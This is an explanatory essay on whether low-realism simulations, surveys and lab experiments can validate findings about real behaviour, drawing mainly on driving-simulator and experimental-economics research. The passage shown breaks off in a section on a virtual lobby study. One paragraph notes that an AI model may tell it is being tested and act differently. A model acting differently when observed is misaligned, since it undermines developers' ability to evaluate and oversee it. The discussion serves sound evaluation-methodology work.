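# Can low-realism simulations validate findings about behaviour from surveys and field data?

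## What does it mean for a simulation to validate a finding?

A simulated environment is an artificial setting, such as a driving simulator, virtual world or software sandbox, where the actions of a person or an AI system don't have their usual consequences. Researchers use these environments to study behaviour that would be dangerous, expensive or slow to study in the real world. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, Groeger and Murphy date the first driving simulator to 1934.

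"Validation" has two meanings here. Researchers may check a claim about real behaviour by seeing whether it holds in a simulation, or they may check the simulation itself by comparing behaviour in it with field data, which are records of behaviour in the real setting the claim is about. A driving simulator result supports a claim about the road only if there is some reason to think that people drive in the simulator roughly as they do on the road. Fildes, Godley and colleagues pointed out in *Perceptual countermeasures simulator validation study* (1997) that most driving researchers of the time simply assumed this.

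Suppose a road authority wants drivers to slow down before a bend and is considering painting bars across the lane. It surveys drivers, and most say they would slow down for the bars. It then tests volunteers in a simulator, and their average speed falls where the bars appear. Finally, it paints the bars on a real road and records the speeds of passing cars with a roadside camera. The three methods measure different things, although they all seem to bear on the claim that the bars slow drivers down.

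### What each method measures

A survey collects self-reports, meaning what people say they prefer, value or would do. Here it measures drivers' predictions about a marking they have never driven over. Self-reports may differ from behaviour because drivers want to look law-abiding. Researchers have studied this explanation most, according to Bailey and Wundersitz (2019) in *The relationship between self-reported and actual driving-related behaviours*, a review that discusses twenty studies in which the two matched poorly. Corbett (2001), in *Explanations for "understating" in self-reported speeding behaviour*, compared reported with observed speeds in six English surveys and found correlations that were statistically significant but low. Drivers observed above the 30 mph limit reported a normal speed lower than the observed one, while those observed below the limit reported a higher one.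 Some of this pattern would occur even if drivers answered honestly, because a single observation will catch some of them driving faster than they normally do.

A more basic problem with road markings is that drivers may respond to them without noticing them, and people cannot predict in a questionnaire how they will react to something they won't notice. In *Additional road markings as an indication of speed limits*, Daniels, Vanrie and colleagues tested short white lines and painted figure 7s, repeated every 50 metres along the road edge, as reminders of a 70 km/h limit in Flanders. The 30 drivers in their simulator steered slightly closer to the centre line when the markings were there. Asked afterwards what had differed between the drives, more than half mentioned neither the markings nor the signs, and a third did not recall the markings even when prompted.

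A simulator records what people do with the wheel and pedals, so the results don't depend on people correctly predicting their own behaviour. But volunteers cannot crash or be fined, and they know that someone is watching. Because Daniels and colleagues told volunteers to keep as close as possible to the speed limit, their experiment could show whether the markings help a willing driver to hold 70 km/h, but little about a driver who would rather do 85. Simulators also make some people sick, which lost Fildes and colleagues a fairly high number of participants, and people who tolerate a simulator may drive differently from those who don't.

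Field data are the final test of a claim about behaviour on real roads, but a measured change in speed is not necessarily an effect of the marking. On the Flemish roads with the line markings, median speeds were 2.76 km/h lower some months after the painting than in the week before it. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute that drop to the markings. However, speeds on similar roads without markings had dropped by even more over the same months. Once Daniels and colleagues subtracted this trend, the estimated effect was a rise of 0.88 km/h. A second analysis put it close to zero. They concluded that the markings had no substantial effect on speed.

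### What "realistic" can mean

A common objection to the simulator evidence is that a simulator is not realistic enough. "Realistic" can refer to several properties, and a simulation can have some of them without the others.

Fidelity is how closely a simulation copies the real setting. Physical fidelity is how closely it copies the setting's appearance, such as the texture of the tarmac or the width of the view. Functional fidelity is how closely it copies the information and actions that matter to the task. In a simulation of the painted bars, the driver must be able to see them from the right distance, judge speed from the passing scene, and brake with a pedal that works like a real one. Psychological fidelity is how closely it reproduces the states of mind that the real setting produces, including attention, effort and the sense of risk.

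The bars that Fildes and colleagues studied on suburban roads in Australia show why a simulator's function should be considered separately from its appearance. The bars were made of anti-skid material a centimetre thick, so drivers felt and heard them as well as saw them. The researchers ran the simulator with the rumble and then, with a new group of 24 drivers, without it, keeping the picture on the screen the same. Drivers slowed in both versions, but they slowed markedly more with the rumble, especially on curves, and better graphics would not have made up for the missing vibration.

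Perceived realism is how real the simulation seems to the person being tested, and it can be higher or lower than the simulation's fidelity would suggest. Slater and colleagues (2022), in *A Separate Reality*, describe a virtual-reality treatment for fear of heights in which a whale swam between tall buildings and patients accepted it without comment. In another study, the researchers staged a quarrel about football in a virtual bar, and some participants objected that football fans would never drink in a bar with that decor.

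Presence is a person's sense of being in the simulated place. Theorists disagree about how it relates to perceived realism. Weber, Weibel and Mast (2021), in *How to Get There When You Are There Already*, propose making perceived realism one of two components of presence, because a modern headset produces the feeling of "being there" almost automatically. Even a world of plain geometric shapes, which hardly anyone would call realistic, can produce it by shutting out everything else. Slater and colleagues pair the sense of place with an illusion that the events are really happening, and they add that people have both illusions while knowing for certain that nothing is real. It is safer for the road authority to measure presence and perceived realism separately. A volunteer may feel present on the virtual road and find it convincing, but still take the bend faster than they would in their own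 car, where they would risk injury and damage.

Psychologists were arguing over "artificial" experiments long before virtual reality headsets. In 1968 Aronson and Carlsmith distinguished mundane realism, how likely an experiment's events are to occur in ordinary life, from experimental realism, how far the experiment involves participants, so that they take it seriously and it affects them. Wilson, Westgate and Aronson (2025), in *The Art of Experimentation in the Laboratory and Online*, illustrate the difference with Cyberball, a computer game of catch in which two other players, whom the participant believes to be real people, stop throwing the participant the ball. The situation is unlike ordinary life, so its mundane realism is low, but people still find it intensely unpleasant, which is a sign of experimental realism.

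Wilson and colleagues give more weight to psychological realism, a later addition closely related to psychological fidelity. It requires that the processes at work in the experiment be the ones at work in everyday life. The experiment doesn't always have to be engaging, because some processes run when people are paying little attention. Driving over painted lines on a familiar road probably involves such processes. If so, a gripping simulator, in which volunteers scan every metre of road for surprises, could be a worse test of the bars than a dull one.

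### Degrees of agreement

Say that the road authority's simulator and camera give these averages:

| Average speed (km/h) | Without bars | With bars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 68 | 61 | −7 |
| Road | 60 | 53 | −7 |

In the simulator the change is right and the level is wrong. Volunteers drive 8 km/h too fast with or without the bars, and they slow by the same amount as drivers on the road. Whether the two methods "agree" depends on how much agreement the authority asks for, and it could ask for any of the following, roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

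1. Same direction: speed falls in both settings.
2. Same ordering: if the authority tries bars, edge lines and a warning sign, the treatment that works best in the simulator also works best on the road, and so on down the list.
3. Same size of effect: speed falls by the same amount.
4. Same rate: the average speed, or the share of drivers over the limit, is the same in both settings.
5. Same individuals: the drivers who slow most in the simulator are the ones who slow most on the road.

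Relative validity means that the simulation agrees with the field in direction or ordering. Absolute validity means that it gives the same numerical values as the field, such as equal rates. Criterion validity means that a person's score in the simulation predicts that person's behaviour in the field. Matching the size of an effect falls between relative and absolute validity, and authors define the boundary differently. Groeger and Murphy include the size of effects in relative validity. Daniels and colleagues describe relative validity as the power of a setting to detect differences between conditions. This is a weaker requirement, since a simulator might detect differences that never appear on a road.

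In the invented figures, the simulator passes on direction and size but fails on rate. Whether it passes on size depends on the unit. A fall of 7 km/h is 10.3 per cent of 68 km/h but 11.7 per cent of 60 km/h, so an authority that measures the change in percentages would find a small mismatch.

If average speeds in the simulator match those on the road both with and without the bars, the change in speed must also match, in size and direction. Agreement about individuals neither guarantees matching speeds nor follows from a matching average change. If every volunteer drove exactly 8 km/h faster in the simulator than on the road, the simulator would rank them perfectly but get every speed wrong. Suppose instead that one driver slows by 14 km/h in the simulator and not at all on the road, while another does the reverse. Their average change is 7 km/h in both places, but the simulator results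 would identify the wrong driver as the one who responds to painted bars.

Real comparisons are rarely as neat as the invented one. At the sites with bars, Fildes and colleagues found that average speeds were 2 per cent lower on the road and 8 per cent lower in the simulator, so the simulator showed the right direction but an effect four times too large. In a later comparison from the same research programme, Triggs, Godley and Fildes (2002) found that drivers reacted to rumble strips in much the same way in both settings but generally drove faster in the real car, whereas in the invented example simulator speeds were 8 km/h too high. Both studies used different people in the simulator and on the road, so neither could test criterion validity.

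A roadside camera has the same limitation unless somebody links each car to a person. TRL, a British transport research body, did this for a survey. It measured speeds unobtrusively at 24 sites, filmed the registration numbers, traced the owners through the licensing agency and sent them questionnaires.

Surveys can be held to the same standards, provided that they measure the same quantity as the field data. In *Evaluating Self-Reported and Attitudinal Indicators as Proxies for Observed Road Safety Behaviour*, Silverans, Meesmann and colleagues compared ten countries and found that those with more self-reported speeding also had more observed speeding on motorways and rural roads. They found no correlation on urban roads. This is evidence about ordering, though it is tentative with so few countries. The comparison can't establish absolute validity, because the survey gives the share of drivers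 who admit to speeding at least once in 30 days, while roadside observation gives the share of driving that is over the limit. The two percentages would differ even if every driver remembered perfectly and told the truth.

Convergent validity is agreement between different methods that are meant to measure the same thing. The road authority has some evidence of it if its survey and its simulator both point to slower driving before it has painted anything. This agreement can't replace a field test. Groeger and Murphy tested 30 drivers in a full-car simulator, in a desktop version running the same software, and on the road with a professional examiner. The two simulators largely agreed with each other, but neither was much help in predicting which drivers would make errors on the road. Thirty people is a small sample for correlations, and part of the gap between simulator and road results may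 come from comparing different kinds of measure, such as reaction times and an examiner's count of faults. Groeger and Murphy also warn that claims of absolute validity usually rest on a failure to find a statistically reliable difference. A study with too few drivers can miss a difference that exists.

### Valid for what?

Validity applies to a particular claim about a particular behaviour, and it doesn't carry over from one experiment to the next just because the simulator is the same. The phrase "a validated simulator", which people in the field use, is therefore misleading. In one experiment by Fildes and colleagues, speeds in a single simulator correlated with road speeds at stop signs and on curves but not at roundabouts, and the pattern of deceleration at stop signs was the opposite of the one on the road. Kaptein, Theeuwes and van der Horst (1996) reviewed such comparisons in *Driving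 simulator validity* and found that mid-level simulators generally reach absolute validity for the routes drivers choose, but only relative validity for speed and steering.

Whether a simulation can validate a finding also depends on how the result will be used. Suppose the speed limit at the bend is 60 km/h. An engineer who wants to know whether bars slow drivers at all can rely on the simulator in the table. An engineer who wants to know whether bars will bring the average speed below the limit would wrongly reject them, because the average with bars is 61 km/h in the simulator but 53 km/h on the road. A court could not use the averages to determine whether one particular driver would have slowed.

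External validity is the broader notion that a result holds for people, places and times other than those in which it was found. Agreement between a simulator and one road is one piece of evidence for it. Stanley Milgram looked for another kind when he repeated his obedience experiments, in which participants followed orders to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. He moved them from Yale University to a shabby office in Bridgeport, and Wilson and colleagues report that compliance was only slightly lower. This showed that Yale's prestige was not essential to the result, but it didn't show how people obey orders at work or in an army. Similarly, a match on one suburban bend doesn't show that the simulator would match driving on motorways.

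Developers of AI models face the same problem as the road authority. Before releasing a model, they can ask it what it would do and get a self-report, or they can watch what it does in a software sandbox with invented files, mock tools and perhaps another language model playing the user. They want to know how the model will behave in deployment, when real users give it real tasks. Often they need a rate, such as how many conversations in a million will go badly wrong, but an artificial test may only support ranking one model against another. The road authority can paint a single bend and wait for the camera data, but a developer worried about a serious harm would rather not get the first field data by causing it. A model may also be able to tell that it is being tested, and may act differently if it can, whereas a volunteer in a driving simulator always knows that it is a simulator.

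## How much does agreement between two imperfect methods prove?

Before painting any bars, the road authority has a survey in which drivers predicted they would slow down and a simulator study in which volunteers did. Both methods can mislead. How much the simulator result should raise the authority's confidence depends on how likely the volunteers would have been to slow down even if the bars had no effect on real drivers.

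### The odds calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is simplest here in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.60 corresponds to odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × P(simulation result | claim true) / P(simulation result | claim false)

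where the prior and posterior odds are the odds before and after the simulation, and the vertical bar means "given that".

After the survey, the authority might give the claim that the bars work a probability of 0.60, or odds of 1.5. The simulation has a probability of 0.8 of showing a drop in speed if the bars work, and 0.3 if they don't, through chance or some flaw in the set-up. When the volunteers slow down, the authority multiplies its odds by 0.8/0.3 and gets 4, a probability of 0.80. If they had not slowed down, it would have multiplied them by 0.2/0.7, giving a probability of 0.30.

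This assumes that the simulator is no more likely to support a false claim when the survey has supported it. Suppose instead that the two methods share a bias, so that the simulator has a 0.7 probability of supporting a false claim that the survey supported. Agreement then raises the probability that the claim is true only from 0.60 to 0.63. The table adds two more invented simulators for comparison.

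| Simulator | P(drop, if bars work) | P(drop, if they don't) | Claim after a drop | Claim after no drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate faults | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Bias shared with survey | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Too few volunteers | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Tends to hide effects | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

The simulator with the shared bias and the one with separate faults detect real effects equally well, and the authority can't tell from agreement between the two methods which simulator it has. The simulator in the last row might, for example, show the bars too faintly. It misses half of all real effects, but a drop in speed there is the most persuasive result in the table, because the known fault makes a drop less likely to appear.

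### Biases that two methods can share

The most obvious shared bias comes from studying the same kind of people. Volunteers for a survey about road safety and volunteers for a driving simulator may both be unusually careful drivers. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) describes weak evidence of this bias among sports-card dealers. Dealers who had refused to join a laboratory experiment later treated customers less generously than those who had joined, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

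Participants may also want to please the researcher, a worry that Levitt and List trace to a psychologist writing in 1908. They give an example from the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. In an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, 22 of 48 players (46 per cent) gave away at least $3 of $10. When the procedure prevented the experimenter from knowing who had given what, only 12 of 77 (16 per cent) did. Data from other experimenters cast doubt on this result, and players may take elaborate secrecy as a sign that the experimenter expects them to be selfish.

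Surveys and simulators usually lack real stakes. In *Trust in Second Life*, the economist Duffy (2010) describes taking part in an experiment in that virtual world, where his stake was worth 38 US cents. He gave his avatar's age instead of his own, doubted that the other player existed, and left without answering the 28 questions at the end. Higher stakes can change what people do. In one dictator experiment that Levitt and List cite, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median gift from 40 to 20 per cent, though another found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40.

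Finally, a designer may build the expected result into both methods. The usual dictator game lets players give money or keep it, so they can depart from pure selfishness only by giving. In separate experiments, Bardsley and List also let players take money from the other person, and the players then gave little. Answers to the question "How much would you give?" would probably agree with the original game's results, because the question leaves out the same option. The road authority would make a similar mistake if it asked drivers only about the bars and then tested them on a virtual road with nothing else to react to.

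### Measuring more than one trait

Researchers who measure only one thing will find it hard to detect a shared bias. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed that psychologists measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one table. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Here is an invented example with two driving habits:

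| | Speeding, questionnaire | Tailgating, questionnaire | Speeding, simulator | Tailgating, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding, questionnaire | (0.80) | | | |
| Tailgating, questionnaire | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Speeding, simulator | 0.40 | 0.30 | (0.70) | |
| Tailgating, simulator | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | (0.70) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which indicate how well each measure agrees with a repeat of itself. The questionnaire score for speeding correlates at 0.40 with speeding in the simulator, but it also correlates at 0.30 with tailgating there, so much of the agreement isn't specific to speeding. The 0.40 alone therefore doesn't show that the two methods pick out roughly the same speeders. This shared part may come from general recklessness, or from a wish to look careful that affects some people in both settings, but we can't tell which from the table alone.

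Campbell and Fiske set four conditions for such a table. Correlations between two measures of the same trait, here 0.40 and 0.35, should be clearly above zero. They should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, which they narrowly do. They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, but those are higher, at 0.60 and 0.50. Finally, the traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method, which takes at least three traits to test properly.

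Real tables often looked worse than this one. In one study, interviewers found that people's attitudes to their father and to their boss correlated at 0.64, which seems to support the idea of a general attitude to authority. The researchers also measured both attitudes with a checklist of descriptive words, and the interview and checklist measures of attitude to the boss correlated at −0.10. Campbell and Fiske point out that without the second method, the researchers might have taken the 0.64 as confirmation.

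*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) reports a similar pattern among 363 volunteers in London. The volunteers filled in a questionnaire about past good deeds, and on another day they played games in which they could share money, trust or cooperate. On a third day, as they left the laboratory, someone asked them to carry boxes, lend a phone or make a donation. Two-thirds of the correlations between decisions in different games were statistically significant. Only one of the 48 correlations between the games and responses to these requests was significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. No correlation between the games and the questionnaire exceeded 0.2. Agreement among the games is therefore poor evidence that they measure how generous people are outside the laboratory, especially as everyone played them in a single session,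 on the same software, for similar small sums.

### When weak agreement is noise

However, only 44 to 73 people faced each request outside the laboratory, and each person faced just one. A low correlation can mean that two methods measure different things, or that they measure the same thing badly. The attenuation formula shows how much difference bad measurement makes:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

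Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people rather than from chance. Suppose that drivers' true tendencies to speed in a simulator and on the road correlate at 0.8. If the simulator score has a reliability of 0.7 and a single roadside observation has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation between the two scores is about 0.47. Even if the true tendencies were perfectly correlated, the scores would be expected to correlate at only about 0.59. Adding a second, equally good roadside observation would raise the reliability of the roadside measure to about 0.67 and the expected correlation from 0.47 to 0.55.

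A person's response to one request for help is a very noisy measure of how helpful they are, and 88 per cent of those asked to carry boxes agreed, which left little variation to predict. If the true correlation between generosity in the games and in ordinary life were 0.5, and the measures had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the observed correlation would be about 0.16. A sample of 50 needs a correlation of roughly 0.28 for statistical significance. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez therefore have good evidence that the games are little use for predicting a single kind act, but we don't yet know whether the games would predict a person's average over fifty such acts.

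The formula is easy to abuse, because a researcher can blame any disappointing correlation on noise. To use it honestly, the researcher has to estimate the reliabilities separately, by repeating the measurements. The formula also assumes that the chance errors in the two methods are unrelated. A shared bias raises the observed correlation while noise lowers it, so a figure of 0.47 may reflect both. Finally, the formula applies to how individuals rank, not to averages. Random error doesn't systematically shrink the average drop in speed at the bars, although it makes a real drop easier to miss, as in the table's row for too few volunteers.

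### Methods with different faults

Scientists in many fields trust a result more when they can get it in several ways. The biologist Richard Levins gave the best-known statement of this idea in 1966, writing about simplified models of animal populations: "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Every such model contains false assumptions, but if models with different false assumptions lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of them.

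The philosopher William Wimsatt later put this in terms of probability. If each of n methods is wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent, then all of them are wrong with probability pⁿ. With p at 0.3, that is 0.09 for two methods and 0.027 for three. If the same fault causes all the errors, the probability stays at 0.3 however many methods the researcher adds.

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that a new method adds support if it can eliminate a rival explanation that the earlier methods left standing. The new method should give the same result if the favoured explanation is true, and fail to give it if the rival is true. Schupbach rejects independence as the standard because many of the best examples in science lack it. In 1827, for example, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, then saw the same movement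 with other kinds of pollen and with powdered minerals. These experiments had nearly everything in common, so a fault in one would probably have been a fault in the others. But the other pollen ruled out the shape of the first grains as the cause, and the minerals ruled out a vital force in living matter.

Suppose that after its survey the authority assigns a probability of 0.60 to the claim that the bars work, 0.30 to the rival explanation that drivers said so only because they could tell what the researchers hoped to hear, and 0.10 to everything else. The authority then tells its simulator volunteers that it is testing a dashboard display, and they still slow down at the bars. If this eliminates the rival and leaves the other possibilities untouched, the claim's probability rises to 0.60/0.70, or 0.86. If the rival had started at only 0.05, eliminating it would have raised the claim's probability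 to just 0.63. Schupbach derives the general result that the benefit depends on how plausible the rival was beforehand.

The cover story rules out the rival explanation that volunteers were trying to please the researcher, although it doesn't make the simulator more realistic. A wider screen would add realism, but volunteers could still be trying to please the researcher. When the main doubt about a survey is that people say what researchers want to hear, a crude simulation that removes this doubt is a better check on the survey than a lifelike one that is open to the same doubt.

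Some philosophers think that agreement proves much less. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that Levins's models can't be independent, because he required them to share a central biological assumption. If several models share a false assumption, they may all agree and all be wrong. Orzack and Sober also objected that agreement between models is a non-empirical form of confirmation, since comparing models involves no observation of real animals. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, reports this second objection and tries to answer it. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova accept that comparing models can suggest hypotheses but deny that it can justify them. Lehtinen takes a middle position, that agreement among models confirms a result indirectly by strengthening its links to other evidence.

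The objection is serious for a traffic simulation whose drivers are software following the designer's rules. It is weaker for a driving simulator, where real people may not do what the designer expected.

### Does a laboratory result have to hold outside?

So far the aim has been to learn about real roads. In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook argued that many experiments have a different aim, which critics overlook when they call them artificial. A researcher may be testing a theory that predicts what should happen in the laboratory, or showing that something can happen, even if it rarely does. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999) called this defence a celebration of external invalidity.

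For example, suppose we want to test the theory that drivers judge their speed by how quickly stripes pass beneath them. If the theory is right, people should slow down when the stripes get closer together, even on a bare screen with no road, car or scenery. If they don't, we have evidence against the theory without needing to know how fast people drive on a suburban bend. Mook adds that artificiality can sometimes strengthen a generalisation. If stripes alone slow people down, the effect doesn't depend on fear of a crash. But the road authority couldn't use a successful test of this kind to estimate how much speeds will fall.

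Levitt and List were concerned with experiments from which economists did draw conclusions about the outside world, mainly games that seem to show people being fair and generous. They model a person's satisfaction as the sum of a moral part and a financial part:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here a is the action, v the stakes, n the social norm against the action and s the degree of scrutiny. Scrutiny raises the moral cost of selfishness without changing the financial gain, so people watched by a researcher should act more generously than they otherwise would. Levitt and List name five things besides money that affect behaviour and can differ between the laboratory and the field: moral considerations, scrutiny, context, who takes part, and the size of the stakes. A laboratory study can overstate or understate generosity, since a parent in front of their children may be under more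 scrutiny than any laboratory volunteer.

Their most striking example is List's experiment with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers who received higher offers supplied better goods, both in an abstract game and with real cards. List then sent buyers to a card show to make similar offers to dealers who did not know they were in an experiment. When dealers thought a buyer could not get the card graded, or would probably not come back, price and quality were only weakly related. Dealers supplied high quality only when their reputation was at risk. The experiment covers one market, and buyers at a card show may expect some dishonest dealing, but the comparison is unusually direct because it involved the same kind of people and the same goods.

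Colin Camerer, another experimental economist, replied that these differences affect behaviour less than Levitt and List suggested, and that experimenters can change most of them when they need to. *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) reports that he found no evidence that experiments built to mirror a particular setting fail to generalise to it. He also distinguished the policy view, that an experiment should forecast behaviour in some target setting, from the science view, that it should uncover general principles. He argued that on the science view, it doesn't matter whether a result carries over to a particular field setting.

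Kessler and Vesterlund think that last step goes too far, because a general principle has to hold somewhere other than the lab where researchers found it. They think that the two sides disagree mostly about the size of effects, and that most experiments are meant to show only the direction. Borrowing a framework from Armin Falk and James Heckman, they treat an outcome as a function of all its causes, Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ). For the size of X₁'s effect to carry over, its contribution must be separable from those of the other causes, and Y must be linear in X₁. For the direction to carry over, Y need only keep moving the same way as X₁ increases, without the other causes reversing the relationship. In the road example, if the bars slowed cautious drivers by 10 km/h and hurried ones by 2, a simulator study with only cautious volunteers would still get the direction right.

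Levitt and List accept that laboratory work can give useful qualitative insights and that a first test of a theory may call for an artificial setting. List has since defended the method in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (2026), arguing that without it economists would have had to rely on whatever data the world happened to provide. Still, the card dealers are a difficult case for the view that laboratory results can be trusted for the direction of an effect. In some conditions at the show, the effect of price on quality almost disappeared, and a policy based on the laboratory result would have achieved little there.

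Evidence about how often this happens is harder to find than arguments about it. *Scientific Inference from Field and Laboratory Economic Experiments* (Tan, Zhao and Zizzo, 2023) surveyed 520 publications and found that field experiments were more likely than laboratory experiments to use the kinds of people and goods that the papers' main claims were about, especially in tests of policy. A closer match makes it more plausible that a result will carry over, but it doesn't show that laboratory results fail to. *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List's response to Camerer, concluded that researchers needed to run more field experiments linking the laboratory to the settings of interest before anyone could make strong claims.

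## Do people move, drive and react in simulators as they do in the real world?

Driving researchers have made many direct comparisons of the kind that Al-Ubaydli and List wanted from economists. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, 2019) covers 44 studies that compared driving in a simulator with driving on a road. The simulator reached absolute or relative validity in about half of them, and in a third its results were not valid. These proportions are not the odds that a particular simulator will work, because the studies differed in the simulators they used, the behaviours they measured and what they counted as real-world driving.

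Wynne and colleagues found no straightforward relationship between a simulator's fidelity and its validity, so low realism doesn't clearly explain the failures. They also criticise papers for often giving too little detail about the simulated road and the statistics, which means a relationship may have gone undetected.

### Which measures transfer

According to Groeger and Murphy's summary, an earlier review by Mullen and colleagues covered 33 validation studies, only six of which found absolute validity. Three of the six concerned speed, and the others physiological responses, ratings of hazards and the time drivers took to brake. Most of the 33 found relative validity for some aspect of driving, usually speed, lane position or timing. Mullen and colleagues thought relative validity was good enough for most research, training and assessment, but they advised researchers to validate each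 simulator for the group of drivers they plan to test in it.

*Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed* (Knapper, Christoph and colleagues, 2015) gives a typical example of relative validity without absolute validity. Sixteen people drove the same route twice in a simulator and twice in the real world. On some stretches they navigated with a paper map or a route guidance system, or talked on the phone. Average speed and speed variation both differed between simulator and road, but the distractions changed each measure in the same direction in both settings. Meuleners and Fraser had 47 drivers follow a set route in a simulator and on the road and also found support for relative validity, according to *Beyond Basics*, a paper on how well simulators reproduce the dynamics of real vehicles.

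### Why good averages can go with bad predictions

Simulators are worse at predicting how a particular person drives. Groeger and Murphy's 30 drivers did seven tasks in each of the two simulators, such as following a car, taking curves and reacting to a pedestrian who stepped into the road. Their overall scores in the two simulators correlated at 0.63, but the correlation with the number of errors the examiner counted on the road was 0.05 for the desktop simulator and 0.11 for the full car. Eleven drivers made at least one error on the road dangerous enough to fail the Irish driving test, but they had not done significantly worse than the others on any task in either simulator.

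Average speeds in the simulators were still sensible, at 48, 53 and 77 km/h where the limits were 50, 60 and 100, and did not differ reliably between the desktop and the full car. Groeger and Murphy did not compare these speeds with speeds on the road, but Knapper and colleagues' results show that averages can respond in the same way in simulators and on the road. A simulator might reproduce average behaviour without reproducing how individuals behave for several reasons.

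People may respond too similarly for anyone to rank them reliably, even when the average response is clear. Suppose that drivers slow down by an average of 7 km/h at the road authority's painted bars, that their true responses have a standard deviation of only 1 km/h, and that a single drive in each setting measures each person's response with a random error of 3 km/h. With 30 drivers, the standard error of the average is about 0.6 km/h, so the drop in speed will be obvious both in the simulator and on the road. But the reliability of each driver's score is 1²/(1² + 3²), or 0.1. Even if every driver's true response were identical in the two settings, the expected correlation between the scores would be only 0.1.

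People also react differently to the simulator. A driver who has played a lot of racing games may go 10 km/h faster in it than on the road, while one who feels slightly sick may go 10 km/h slower. If each of them drives both with and without the bars, these differences mostly cancel when the researcher subtracts one speed from the other, but they remain in any score for how fast or how well that person drives overall.

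Finally, driving may not be a single skill. Within each simulator, drivers who did well at one task were not generally better at the others, and only about 15 per cent of the correlations between tasks were statistically significant. The examiner's categories of error were nearly as unrelated. Five of the 36 correlations between them were significant, and none remained so after correction for the number of comparisons. A total score over seven simulator tasks therefore combines largely separate things, as does a total of errors on a test route. If the simulator tests car-following and the examiner marks people down for not using their mirrors, the two scores won't correlate much, even if the simulator copies the road perfectly. Groeger and Murphy conclude that the situations and measures must match closely in the two settings to have any real chance of finding validity.

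With so few drivers, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.45, which rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. But *Enhancing Driving Ability in Older Adults through Health Exercises and Physical Activity* notes that Lee and colleagues found a significant positive correlation between simulator and on-road performance. A simulator with Groeger and Murphy's results is still no basis for deciding whether a particular person is fit to drive, though it might work well for comparing road markings.

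### Crossing a road on foot

A pedestrian in a virtual-reality headset can cross a simulated road by actually walking if the room is big enough. Participants in road-crossing experiments usually do this, according to *The Use of Virtual Reality to Alter Physical Activity* (Spitzer and Graham, 2025), a review of studies on how streets affect walking and cycling. Longer walks don't fit in a laboratory, so participants steer with a joystick, swing their arms or just stand and look. Researchers then rely mainly on questionnaires, so these studies are somewhat like surveys with more realistic images. When researchers do record movement, it can be hard to interpret. In one study they took speed with a hand controller as a sign of enjoyment, and in another they took speed of arm-swinging as a sign of stress.

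Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether wearing a headset makes people take more risks, even when they physically walk. Wiczorek and Protzak (2022), in *Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians' road crossing*, cite an earlier comparison in which people made riskier crossing decisions in virtual reality than on real streets, but in their own work, people behaved more safely in the headset.

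Two experiments tested a walking frame that detects the kerb and vibrates cuffs on the user's upper arms to remind them to stop and look for traffic. In one, 23 people aged 65 or over wore a headset and crossed a virtual street 36 times, with a simulated version of the device switched on for half of the crossings. In the other, 26 people of similar age used a working prototype on a half-kilometre route with 13 crossings through quiet streets in Berlin, once with the device on and once with it off.

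The device made people turn their heads more often in both settings, by about 22 per cent in the headset and 8 per cent on the street, though the increase on the street was only marginally significant. In the headset, people stopped slightly more often with the device than without it, but this difference was also marginal. Hardly anyone stopped on the real streets, so Wiczorek and Protzak instead timed how long people took to approach the kerb, and found that the device made no difference. Seventy per cent of those in the headset agreed that the device increased traffic safety, while 30 per cent of those on the street called it helpful or rather helpful.

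Differences other than the use of virtual reality probably explain some of this gap. The simulated device never made a mistake, whereas the prototype missed 8 per cent of kerbs and sometimes vibrated at trees or passers-by. The laboratory floor was flat, so nobody had to watch where they stepped. The two groups also answered differently worded questions about the device.

Wiczorek and Protzak suggest that their result may fit the earlier ones because behaviour in virtual reality is more extreme than in the real world. This isn't much help for planning a study, since it fits both riskier and safer behaviour and doesn't predict which to expect. Considering each behaviour separately seems more promising. Stopping at the kerb is a rule people learn as children, and volunteers in a road safety experiment have time to remember it. Choosing whether to step out in front of a particular car depends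 on judging its distance and speed and on being afraid of it, and a headset could weaken both the judgement and the fear. The same person might stop at the kerb more often in virtual reality but also accept smaller gaps in the traffic. To find out, researchers would have to measure both behaviours in the same people on matching virtual and real roads.

### Noticing things in a lobby

People in a headset also seem to pay more attention to their surroundings, which matters for any study of what they notice. In *Virtual Field Studies*, Mäkelä, Radiah and colleagues (2020) built a virtual copy of a university lobby with a large public screen to see whether the copy would reproduce the "honeypot effect", in which a few people standing around a screen attract other people's attention.

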